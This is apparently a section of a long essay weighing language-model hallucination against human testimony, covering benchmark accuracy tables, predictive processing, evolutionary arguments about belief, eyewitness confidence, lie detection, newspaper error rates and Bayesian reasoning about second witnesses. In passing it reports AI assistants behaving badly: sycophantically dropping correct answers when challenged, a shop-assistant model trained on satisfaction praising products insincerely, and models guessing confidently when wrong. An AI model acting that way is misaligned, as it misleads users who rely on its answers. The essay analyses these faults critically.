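Comparing models by hallucination rate can also be misleading. Suppose two models each answer 5% of the questions wrong. One answers 50% right and abstains on the rest, so its hallucination rate is 5/50, or 10%. The other answers 90% right and abstains on the rest, so its rate is 5/10, or 50%, although it makes no more errors and gets far more questions right. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach such a rate by hardly ever answering. For deciding whether to believe a statement, the useful figure is the share of a model's definite answers that are right.

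### What current models get wrong from memory

A new version of the benchmark came out in October 2026, with 3,000 questions and the ones that had become too easy removed. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

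The table compares them with earlier models. The Gemini 3 Pro row combines two figures from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points higher than Grok 4's 39%. All figures are percentages, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
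|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | late 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | late 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 53 | 40 | 7 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | autumn 2026, new questions | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | autumn 2026, new questions | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93 |

The newest models were wrong much less often than those of a year earlier, even though they were tested on a set without the easiest questions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on the older set, at 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

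All these models began by learning to predict text, yet their shares of wrong answers range from 5% to 49%. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger networks, better corpora or post-training. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, however, the share of wrong answers fell by 35 points while the share of right answers rose by only about 6, so most of the drop came from abstaining more often. But abstaining often doesn't by itself make the remaining answers more reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most questions, and the answers it gave were still no more reliable than GPT-5's.

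Which of the two newest models is the better source depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore the better source if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

These rates don't apply to everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they used the results of existing models to keep the set difficult. A model that is wrong on 22% of such questions may be wrong far less often about national capitals.

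Artificial Analysis has also changed its general ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to avoiding hallucination (1 minus the hallucination rate). Under these weights, a model that is right on 60% of the questions and wrong on 4% raises its score by answering one more only if it is at least 59% likely to be right. This partly follows the reform that Kalai and colleagues proposed, but the threshold shifts with the model's other answers, and the model isn't told what it is.

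### Answers with a search engine or a test

A model that can look things up doesn't need to remember as much. Google DeepMind (2025) tests recall and search separately in its FACTS benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions it had to answer from memory, and 55% lower on questions it could research. These are the company's results for its own models, and they don't show how often either model was wrong. Kalai and colleagues write that some models get nearly all of SimpleQA right. Those models presumably had a search engine, since the best of the four in the later experiment got 71% right on default settings.

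Search doesn't remove the reason to guess, because some questions have no findable answer. A model that has learned always to name a date will still name one when asked for the birthday of someone who never published it.

Developers can check a model's code by running tests. Live in the Future cites OpenAI's figure of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The article argues that bluffing doesn't work when the evaluator is a compiler. This is right in that broken code earns no points, but on SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software repairs, a wrong repair and an admission of failure both score zero, so a model loses nothing by submitting code that probably doesn't work. That code may mislead a user who doesn't run the tests, but if she runs them, she finds out that the repair failed. To check an unfamiliar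 date or court case, she would have to look it up elsewhere.

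## Whether human minds were trained on truth

The argument from statistics assumes that a system cannot be truthful if its training objective doesn't include truth. If so, the same might hold for people. Natural selection spread the genes of whoever left the most surviving descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain then learns by predicting its own sensory input, much as a language model learns by predicting text. When defenders of language models reply that people are statistical too, they are referring to these two processes.

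### Evolution, prediction and a child's sum

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, set out this reply in February 2026. He thinks people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that built a system with what the system does. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction. But the genome can't contain things that vary between people and cultures, such as a language's vocabulary or a mother's face, and it is too small to hold much of what it could in theory, such as how to walk. So evolution produced brains that learn from experience. On Alexander's account, they learn mainly by predicting the next sensation and adjusting when the prediction fails. This gives them a working picture of the world, including facts about tigers and a method for adding numbers.

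A child doing a sum adds the units and carries the one. She isn't thinking about reproduction or predicting a sensation, although Alexander suggests that she learned addition partly because it correctly predicted what her teacher would say after "three plus three is". He admits that this is oversimplified.

He compares AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to the prediction of sensations. He cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To predict the next token in this task, the network represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves to compare them, rather than looking up how often one token follows another.

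Alexander's argument works against anyone who infers what a trained system does from its training objective alone. But he was writing about whether AIs think, and he leaves hallucination and the difference between tokens and sensations for later. He calls human and AI prediction close but not exact analogues, and accepts that differences in what each system learned to predict might matter. They do matter for reliability, because a man who wrongly predicts that a tiger will walk past him gets bitten, while a network that predicts the words "the tiger walked past" is penalized only if the author wrote something else.

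A child can learn sums both by predicting her teacher's answers and by checking them herself. If her teacher always said that three plus three is seven, predicting the teacher would teach her the wrong answer, but she could discover the mistake by counting on her fingers.

### How far neuroscience supports the comparison

Alexander's middle level comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its guesses. A simple version of the correction is

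new estimate = expectation + k × (signal − expectation)

where k lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the signal is precise compared with the expectation. Suppose a woman picks up a milk carton that she expects to weigh 1,000 grams, and the signal from her hand corresponds to 400. If k is 0.8, her new estimate is 520 grams. Over time, such errors also change what she expects from cartons.

Like the pretraining formula, this formula has no term for truth. The carton's actual weight affects her estimate only through the signal from her hand. Her estimates tend to be accurate because that signal depends on the carton, and they would go wrong if her hand were numb.

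Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain works this way. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, write that the view of perception as inference now dominates the neurosciences, but Friston developed much of the theory himself. Walsh, McGovern and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception*, note that critics say these models lack empirical support.

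Some of the best evidence concerns early vision. The theory places predictions in the deep layers of the visual cortex and errors in the layers near the surface. *RDoC Framework Through the Lens of Predictive Processing* cites high-resolution brain scans in which expectations triggered activity in the deep layers and unexpected events triggered it near the surface. This supports the theory for one stage of seeing, but it doesn't show that people learn history the same way. *Sensing the World Through Predictions and Errors*, an editorial introducing a research collection on the subject, says that even some basic assumptions about prediction in perception need more testing.

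People do predict words. They read predictable words faster, and their brains respond to them less strongly. But *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that language models have become much better than people at predicting the next word, partly because they can recall exact words from many pages earlier, so their predictions increasingly differ from human ones. Researchers have also used models to predict brain activity during language use. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) objects that nobody yet has a criterion for distinguishing a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

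The evidence therefore does not establish that a person is a predictor in the same sense as a language model. The parity objection does not need that claim, because natural selection did not select beliefs for their truth either.

### Whether natural selection favours true beliefs

In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga pointed out that natural selection acts on behaviour, and that a false belief can produce useful behaviour when it is combined with the right desire. He imagined a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to pet a tiger but believes that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. Because Paul runs away, he survives as well as a man who is afraid of tigers.

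Plantinga concluded that if nothing guided evolution, the probability that human faculties are reliable is low or impossible to estimate. He argued that anyone who accepts this loses the reason to trust any belief, including the belief in unguided evolution. He was attacking naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God.

A common reply is that true beliefs are more useful than false ones. Paul's belief happens to suit one desire, but he will have others. If he wants to keep a tiger away from his children, he will tell them to stand still. A false belief helps only when it happens to fit what he wants, while a true one is useful for every task. This reply is strong for beliefs that people act on in many ways and are soon hurt by getting wrong, such as beliefs about distances or food. It is weak for beliefs about the origin of the universe, because our ancestors could be completely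 wrong about that and still raise children.

Even where accuracy matters, selection can favour errors of the cheaper kind. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass costs an animal 1 unit of fitness, and staying put when the rustle is a tiger costs 1,000. If p is the probability of a tiger, running pays whenever

1,000 × p > 1

or p is above 0.1%. If one rustle in 500 is a tiger, the animal does best to run every time. An animal that ran because it believed there was a tiger would then be wrong 499 times in 500. But selection would favour equally an animal that believed there was probably no tiger and ran anyway, so the calculation leaves open which beliefs evolution produced.

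Sharon Street applied a related argument to values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People who felt they had reason to care for their children left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not there are objective truths about value. A realist, who thinks such truths hold whatever anyone feels, must either call the match between those truths and our feelings a coincidence or claim that selection favoured people who grasped the truths. Street considers the second option a worse scientific explanation than the one about descendants. Beliefs about tigers differ, since one can hardly explain why it helped to believe a tiger was near without mentioning tigers.

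The same test works for language models. One can't explain why a model answers "Canberra" without mentioning where Australia's government sits, but the superstition about broken mirrors is enough to explain what a model writes about them. Defenders of models and defenders of human reason therefore both have to show, for each domain, that something in the process that shaped the answers or beliefs depended on the facts. A woman can see where the cup on her desk is, but a model working from its training text has no information about it. For national capitals, both normally depend on what other people have said.

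A model is easier to defend than human minds in one respect, because people can check its answers against records it had no part in producing, as Artificial Analysis does with its benchmark questions. Anyone who tries to answer Plantinga by checking human beliefs has to use human faculties for the check. Where somebody knows the answers, people can therefore measure a model's accuracy instead of guessing at it from how developers trained the model.

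### Passing on and finding out

A critic can accept all this and still argue that people have a way of finding things out that models lack. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish two kinds of human learning. In transmission, people adopt what others say or do, regardless of how it relates to the world. In truth-seeking, they use evidence to work out what the world is like and revise their conclusions when new evidence conflicts with them. The psychologists group language models with writing, print and libraries as technologies for transmission, and argue that nothing in the models' training is designed for truth-seeking.

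They don't claim that people seek only truth. Children will copy a long demonstration exactly, including steps that don't affect the result, and they accept what others tell them until other evidence directly contradicts it. An adult who learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and has never been there, is repeating what somebody told her when she says so. The parity objection is strong for statements of this kind.

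Yiu and colleagues tested what transmission alone can achieve by asking children, adults and models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove. Adults chose the object that would work in 96% of such problems, and children aged three to seven did so in 85%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76%, and four other models scored between 9% and 59%. All five models are long out of date.

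In other experiments, the researchers used a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Four-year-olds tried blocks and worked out which ones made it light up, but several models given a description of the children's tests did not. The comparison was uneven because the children chose their own tests.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), again including Gopnik, removed this difference in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. Adults and six models could put any combination of four objects on a machine and see whether it switched on. Under one rule, any one of the special objects switched the machine on, and under the other, all of them had to be on it at once. The table shows how often the adults and each model identified both the special objects and the rule.

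| | Any one is enough | All needed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

The second rule is harder because seeing the machine switch on once is weaker evidence. If it switches on with objects A and B, either one alone might have been enough, or it might need both. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and when it solved the harder problem it used about as many tests as the successful adults (10.4 compared with 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasize that most models fell short of the best human participants, but they chose those participants because their answers were perfect.

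The percentages for models are rough, because each rule had only six arrangements of objects and each model attempted them four times with its decoder's randomness turned off. The setting is also tiny and artificial. Still, the results count against the claim that a system built by predicting text cannot discover a causal fact by experiment. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models share the adult bias towards the first rule, so models and adults make similar mistakes on this kind of task.

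The experiment also shows how much people gain from running their own tests. Under the harder rule, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and results. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% of them succeeded. Mismatched results could mislead anybody, so the comparison between those who ran tests and those who watched is better evidence of the gain.

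### A learner that cannot affect its input

During pretraining, a model is in a worse position than the watchers. It receives documents that people wrote for other purposes, and its predictions don't affect which document comes next. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare this to learning about the world only from overheard conversations, with the speakers and the year changing every few minutes. A listener who hears that a woman drew her sword and shouted that heretics must die can't tell whether this is history, a fantasy novel or a video game. Kulveit and colleagues think some hallucinations are what we should expect from a system trained this way.

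A brain can also reduce its errors by acting. If a man isn't sure whether the shape in the hall is a coat or a burglar, he can turn on the light. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a difference of degree between brains and models, because a model's output also has effects, and developers can arrange for the model to receive the results. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how this works with tools. The model can predict a command to a program, and the program's output is added to the text that the model continues. GeneGPT, which queries genetics databases in this way, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Other differences between the models may account for part of that gap.

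The claim that a model can't test anything is true of pretraining but not of a model that can run code or search. It is also untrue of the part of post-training in which a program checks the model's answers, since the model tries something and the result changes its parameters. Yiu and colleagues conceded that systems trained by acting in an environment may come closer to truth-seeking, but they thought training on human ratings might be another form of transmission.

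After release, a language model usually doesn't learn from its mistakes as a person does. A woman who burns her hand on a pan will be careful the next day. A chatbot that discovers its mistake by searching can correct the answer it is writing, but its parameters stay the same, so it may make the same mistake with the next user unless its developers store the correction or train on it. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to shorten the delay before models learn from their use, for instance by training new versions on users' conversations.

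But a shorter feedback loop doesn't guarantee truer answers. Suppose a model invents a stranger's birthday, users copy the date onto websites, and the next version trains on those pages. That version will predict the pages well and still have the date wrong. A person who starts a rumour and later hears it from three neighbours can be misled in the same way. Feedback makes a source more reliable about birthdays only if the feedback depends on when people were born.

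### The seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the longest list of differences. They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each with a stage in a language model, and find a "fault line" at every one. The table's last column gives an assessment for models with tools and post-training.

| Fault line | People, according to the paper | Models, according to the paper | With tools and post-training |
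|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text | Holds in part, as many models receive images and live data but don't explore with a body |
| Parsing | Take in whole situations | Split text into tokens | Holds of the first step only |
| Experience | Draw on memories, concepts and a sense of how objects behave | Draw on associations between words | Holds in part, as saved notes can record past events |
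| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own | Disputed, as rewards shape behaviour but may not create goals |
| Causality | Reason with causes | Rely on correlations | Too strong, given GPT-5's experiments |
| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can hold back | Must always answer | False as stated |
| Value | Have commitments and suffer for errors | Have nothing at stake | Largely holds |

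The claim about metacognition bears most directly on false answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models cannot recognise when they don't know something, and that no internal signal of confidence underlies a model's expressions of uncertainty. A model must always produce tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know". The units that make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions about unfamiliar names are an internal signal of roughly the kind that the paper rules out, and GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions in SimpleQA. It would be correct to make the weaker claim that models often misjudge how likely they are to be right.

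The paper's example of parsing is software that splits "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". This split happens before the network has processed anything, so the paper is comparing the end of human perception with the start of the model's processing. Later layers combine the pieces with the rest of the sentence. Splitting words causes some errors, such as miscounted letters, but these affect only a small part of what people ask about.

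The example for grounding is a transcript containing the words "say that again and see what happens". A model may fail to recognise the threat because it can't hear the tone of voice, but neither can a person reading the transcript. On images and sound, Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that the model receives them in processed form and doesn't explore the world through movement. That is a real difference, but a source can report some facts reliably without exploring anything, as the station loudspeaker does when it announces the right platform using only a working sensor.

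Motives and values can make testimony more or less reliable, because a witness with something at stake has a reason to be careful and sometimes a reason to lie. The paper argues that training on human ratings gives a model no values and only adjusts its statistical tendencies. As evidence of how badly this can go, it cites models that said a woman should not be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted that she might be tortured for the same purpose. The training seems to have taught them to object to the word "harass" rather than to weigh harms. Yet adjusting a model's statistical tendencies is enough to make it reliable, provided that the adjustment makes true answers sufficiently frequent.

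Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard search engines and other tools as only partial remedies because they don't give the model beliefs. Cabitza and Colombo answer with the case of two doctors who use the same model. One asks it questions directly, while the other uses it through a system that retrieves passages from an accredited clinical guideline, shows where sources conflict, and makes the doctor verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. The model has no more beliefs in the second case than in the first, but the second arrangement catches errors that the first would miss.

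This illustration is plausible but includes no measured error rates. It supports trusting the arrangement more than trusting the model, since the second doctor relies on the guideline and her own check. A critic who says only that nobody should accept a diagnosis from a model alone could agree with all of it.

### What a shared feature can prove

The parity objection can refute the premise that every source with a certain feature is unreliable, but it doesn't show that language models are reliable. Similarly, the fact that chanterelles are edible refutes the claim that all wild mushrooms are poisonous, but it doesn't show that any other wild mushroom is safe to eat.

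Bayes' rule shows how much a feature F should affect confidence in a source:

odds(reliable, given F) = odds(reliable) × P(F | reliable) / P(F | unreliable)

Suppose F is "came from a process that did not score truth". If this is true of every person and every model, the probability of F is 1 for reliable and unreliable sources alike, so learning that a source has F doesn't change the odds that it is reliable. A narrower feature can change the odds if it is more common among unreliable sources. For example, if 10% of reliable sources and 60% of unreliable ones have never had an error corrected by the facts they talk about, learning this about a source divides the odds that it is reliable by six.

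One response to the parity objection is to accept it and distrust people as well. This is consistent, but the critic would then have to distrust the engineers whose testimony is their only source for how language models are trained. Another response is to drop the general premise and argue from measured error rates, which makes the dispute about particular models and questions.

The critic can also name a relevant difference between people and models. Plantinga, for example, could cite his belief that God designed human faculties to arrive at truth. Critics who don't share that belief usually point to correction by the world, which people receive and a model in pretraining doesn't. But some human sources lack it too. Historians today can't check the date of the Battle of Waterloo against the battle itself, yet they can be reliable about it because contemporaries could check it and later writers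 copied it with some care.

The critic therefore has to claim that nobody along the chain from the event to the statement could check the statement, or that it changed on the way. Both claims are false when a well-trained model answers a question about Waterloo. The second is often true of facts that the corpus mentions only once, which the model may garble. No such chain connects the corpus to what happened in a particular street this morning. A witness who was standing there can report what she saw, while a model would need a camera or somebody's report.

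## How accurate human testimony is, and how its errors are caught

A witness who saw what happened can still give a false report, because errors can enter at several points before anyone hears it. People who defend language models by saying that humans err too are referring to errors like these, but the comparison depends on how common they are and how they are caught.

### From the event to the statement

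Suppose a woman sees a man snatch a bag and run off. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) lists things she can't control that affect how well she sees him: the light, how long he is in view, whether he carries a weapon, how stressed she is and whether they are of the same race. Her memory also fades with time, so it matters how soon the police test it.

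The wording of a question can further distort a witness's memory. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third.

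Changing one verb in the question more than doubled the number of false reports, although two-thirds of the students who heard that verb still answered correctly. The verb may have altered the other students' memories, or only their guesses about what must have happened, but either way the listener gets a false answer. The wording of a prompt can also mislead a language model, as when a user asks about the Moon landing in the style of a conspiracy site.

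Even if the woman remembers the thief correctly, she may have a reason to say something else, such as a grudge or an insurance claim. She also has to put what she saw into words that other people will repeat. A police report can turn "I think that's him" into "she identified him", which leaves out her doubt.

### When a confident witness is right

By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in more than 70% of them. Wixted and Wells think the large majority of these mistakes were honest. The figure includes only errors that came to light, so it doesn't show how often eyewitnesses are wrong in general.

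Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes before picking out Ronald Cotton's photograph as that of the man who had raped her, and then said, "I think this is the guy." After the police confirmed her choice, she became more and more certain, and she identified him confidently at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In the DNA exonerations that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, every mistaken eyewitness was likewise highly confident at trial, but most had been unsure at the start.

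Wixted and Wells reviewed experiments with staged crimes and studies of real police lineups. They conclude that an adult witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the police are testing her memory for the first time, the lineup is fair, the officer doesn't influence her choice, and she says immediately how sure she is. A fair lineup contains one suspect and at least five people who look like him and whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks at random from a fair lineup of six photographs has only a one in six chance of picking the suspect, whereas if all six showed suspects, any choice would incriminate somebody.

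Low confidence on a first test is a warning sign under any procedure, but high confidence is reassuring only if the procedure was sound. Some American courts go further. New Jersey's instruct jurors that an eyewitness's confidence is generally unreliable. The American Psychological Association cited an experiment in which as many as 40% of witnesses who picked somebody were wrong, despite saying they were at least 90% sure. Wixted and Wells reply that such warnings are justified only for poor procedures and for confidence expressed later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* reports that other psychologists argue confidence can be informative even when the procedure was imperfect.

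People who are mistaken therefore often express doubt, provided that somebody asks early and writes down the answer. Language models can express doubt too, though rewards for right answers may make their probabilities a worse guide to whether they are right. Nobody could return Thompson to her state of mind before the police confirmed her choice, but users who suspect they have led a chatbot towards an answer can ask again in a new conversation without the hint. If the chatbot keeps no notes on earlier conversations, it starts each new one from the same parameters.

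### Telling lies from truths

Some false statements are lies, and people are poor at spotting them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether somebody was lying. The judges didn't know the speakers and had no special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

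About half the statements in such experiments are lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the implications. If only one statement in ten were a lie, and people judged with the same skill, they would call 398 of 1,000 statements lies. Of those, 47 would be lies and 351 would be true, so 88% of their accusations would be false. They would judge 596 statements correctly, while a listener who believed everybody would be right about 900.

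American courts nevertheless instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanour. Experience doesn't seem to help either. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones in a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo.

People detect lies much better when they know what a speaker stands to gain. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) created an incentive that predicted who would lie, and judges who knew about it detected lies almost perfectly. Real motives are probably less informative, since this one was designed to be predictive. The nearest thing to a motive in a language model is what its training rewarded. Anyone who knew that Liang and colleagues had trained their shop assistant on customer satisfaction had good reason to doubt its praise for a product, however sincere it sounded.

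### Errors in newspapers and in AI assistants' answers

Newspapers provide more data on ordinary factual statements, because researchers have been counting their errors since 1936. They usually send a published story to somebody named in it and ask what is wrong. In the largest American study, published in 2005, Scott Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers and received replies about 3,287 of them. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that these people found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. The most common was a misquotation, which they found in 21%. According to Stray, the share rises to 61% if one adds complaints about matters of judgement, such as emphasis or omissions. Earlier studies had put it between 41% and 60%.

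People named in a news story may claim errors that aren't there, because they are mistaken or dislike how they come across. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast asked reporters about the errors their sources had claimed, and the reporters disputed most of them. Slate notes that most of the errors recorded in Maier's research were fairly minor, such as a wrong age or job title.

The 48% is also a share of stories and not of statements. If a story makes 30 factual claims, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

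1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

So a newspaper can be right in 98% of its claims and still have an error in almost half its stories.

The best-known figures on how AI assistants handle news come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists checked 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The most common were problems with sources, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%, with little difference between the assistants. Three of the four assistants named Francis as the current Pope weeks after he died, and Copilot did so in an answer that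 also gave the date of his death.

The 45% for AI assistants and Maier's 48% for newspapers measure different things, so they don't show that AI assistants are about as accurate as newspapers. Most of the 45% isn't about factual accuracy, and Maier counted minor errors that the broadcasters left out of their headline figure. The closest match to his 48% is in the broadcasters' detailed results for ChatGPT, where journalists found an inaccuracy of some size in 349 of 678 answers, or 51%. That figure and Maier's still come from very different tests.

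| | Maier's newspapers | AI assistants in the BBC/EBU study |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Local news and feature stories | Answers to widely asked news questions |
| Who looked for errors | People named in the stories | Journalists at the broadcasters |
| Main basis for the statements | Reporting and interviews | Pages that others had published |
| Any factual error | 48% of stories | 51% of answers (ChatGPT only) |

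A reporter has to find out what happened, whereas the assistants could usually look up what reporters had already written. The broadcasters removed technical blocks so that the assistants could read their pages. The journalists knew the subjects professionally, but their employers compete with AI assistants for an audience. A fair comparison would give reporters and assistants the same questions and have the same people check all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

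The results are also over a year old, and they vary by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The BBC's part of the study suggests rapid improvement, with significant problems falling from 51% of answers in December 2024 to 37% by mid-2025. But Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication presented in January 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026.

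### How many errors anyone corrects

The BBC/EBU study says that all news organisations make mistakes but have "robust processes" for correcting them. Maier's research gives some reason to doubt those processes. In *Let's Talk* (Nieman Reports), he describes following up 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of them, or just under 2%. Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the error, and 130 complaints led to four corrections.

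Those were American newspapers in the 2000s, and many of the errors were too small to deserve a correction. A large public broadcaster today may do much better. Still, a corrections procedure doesn't necessarily catch many errors. Maier writes that error rates drop markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold people accountable for mistakes.

Listeners also guard against being misinformed, which Dan Sperber and colleagues called "epistemic vigilance" in 2010. They consider whether the speaker is likely to know, whether she means well, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. Hesitation is one clue that a speaker may be wrong, as it was when Thompson first looked at the photographs. The AI assistants offered few such clues. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the broadcasters complained that the assistants sounded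 just as confident when they were wrong.

In court, cross-examination extends this vigilance. A lawyer asks the witness where she was standing and what was in the way, then compares her replies with one another and with the other evidence. A user can similarly ask a model for its source, but she has to open the page, because the citation may not support the claim. Pressing the model is less useful. A BBC/EBU toolkit for developers lists sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, among the faults of AI assistants, so a model that changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may have abandoned a correct one. It doesn't prove much if the model keeps its answer either, since the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents also maintained their claims when challenged.

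A person who often misleads her neighbours loses their trust, and fear of this may keep her careful. A model has no such fear, but its record is easier to measure than hers. Testers can put thousands of questions to one version, and the results are useful to everyone who uses that version in the same way, but are no longer a reliable guide once the developer replaces it. People can also blame someone else for a model's errors. In a survey that the BBC published alongside the study, 42% of adults said that errors in an AI summary would make them trust the original news source less.

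The law can punish a witness who lies under oath, although the threat does little to prevent an honest mistake. When the threat does deter lying, it is because the witness can foresee the punishment. Developers can penalize a chatbot's wrong answers during training, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. Stating the penalty in the question can also help, as it did when Kalai and colleagues told four models how they would score errors. Penalties on the companies, such as damages for a harmful falsehood, give them a reason to train and test their models more carefully.

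### What a second witness adds

Courts and newspapers also look for a second source. How much it should add to a listener's confidence depends on whether its errors are independent of the first source's. A problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous illustrates this.

In a certain city, 15% of the taxis are blue and 85% are green. A taxi hits a parked car at night, and a witness says it was blue. Tests show that she names the right colour 80% of the time, whichever colour the taxi is. In 100 accidents of this kind, she would say "blue" for 12 of the 15 blue taxis and 17 of the 85 green ones. She would therefore be right in 12 of the 29 cases where she says "blue", or 41%. Many people put the chance that the taxi was blue at 80%, because they overlook how rare blue taxis are.

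The calculation is easier to extend to a second witness with odds. The odds that the taxi was blue start at 15 to 85. By Bayes' rule, the first witness's report multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, because she says "blue" for 80% of blue taxis and 20% of green ones. The odds are then 60 to 85. If a second witness also says "blue", is also right 80% of the time, and errs independently of the first, her report multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 240 to 85. The probability that the taxi was blue rises to 74%.

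Suppose the second witness didn't see the taxi and only repeats what the first one told her. She would say "blue" whenever the first witness did, whatever the taxi's colour, so her report multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 41%. German research that Porlezza and colleagues cite found that newspapers passed on news agencies' errors without correcting them. Ten newspapers that repeat the same agency report without checking it provide no more evidence than one.

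Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let c be the chance that the second witness copies the first, and suppose that otherwise she judges independently with the same 80% accuracy. Her report then multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

In this example c is also the correlation between the two witnesses' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Probability of a blue taxi after both reports |
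|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.77 | 45% |
| 1 | 41% |

Witnesses' errors can be correlated even if the witnesses never talk to each other. Two people who saw something through the same dirty window, or under the same orange street lamp, could make the same mistake.

### Asking one model twice, or several models once

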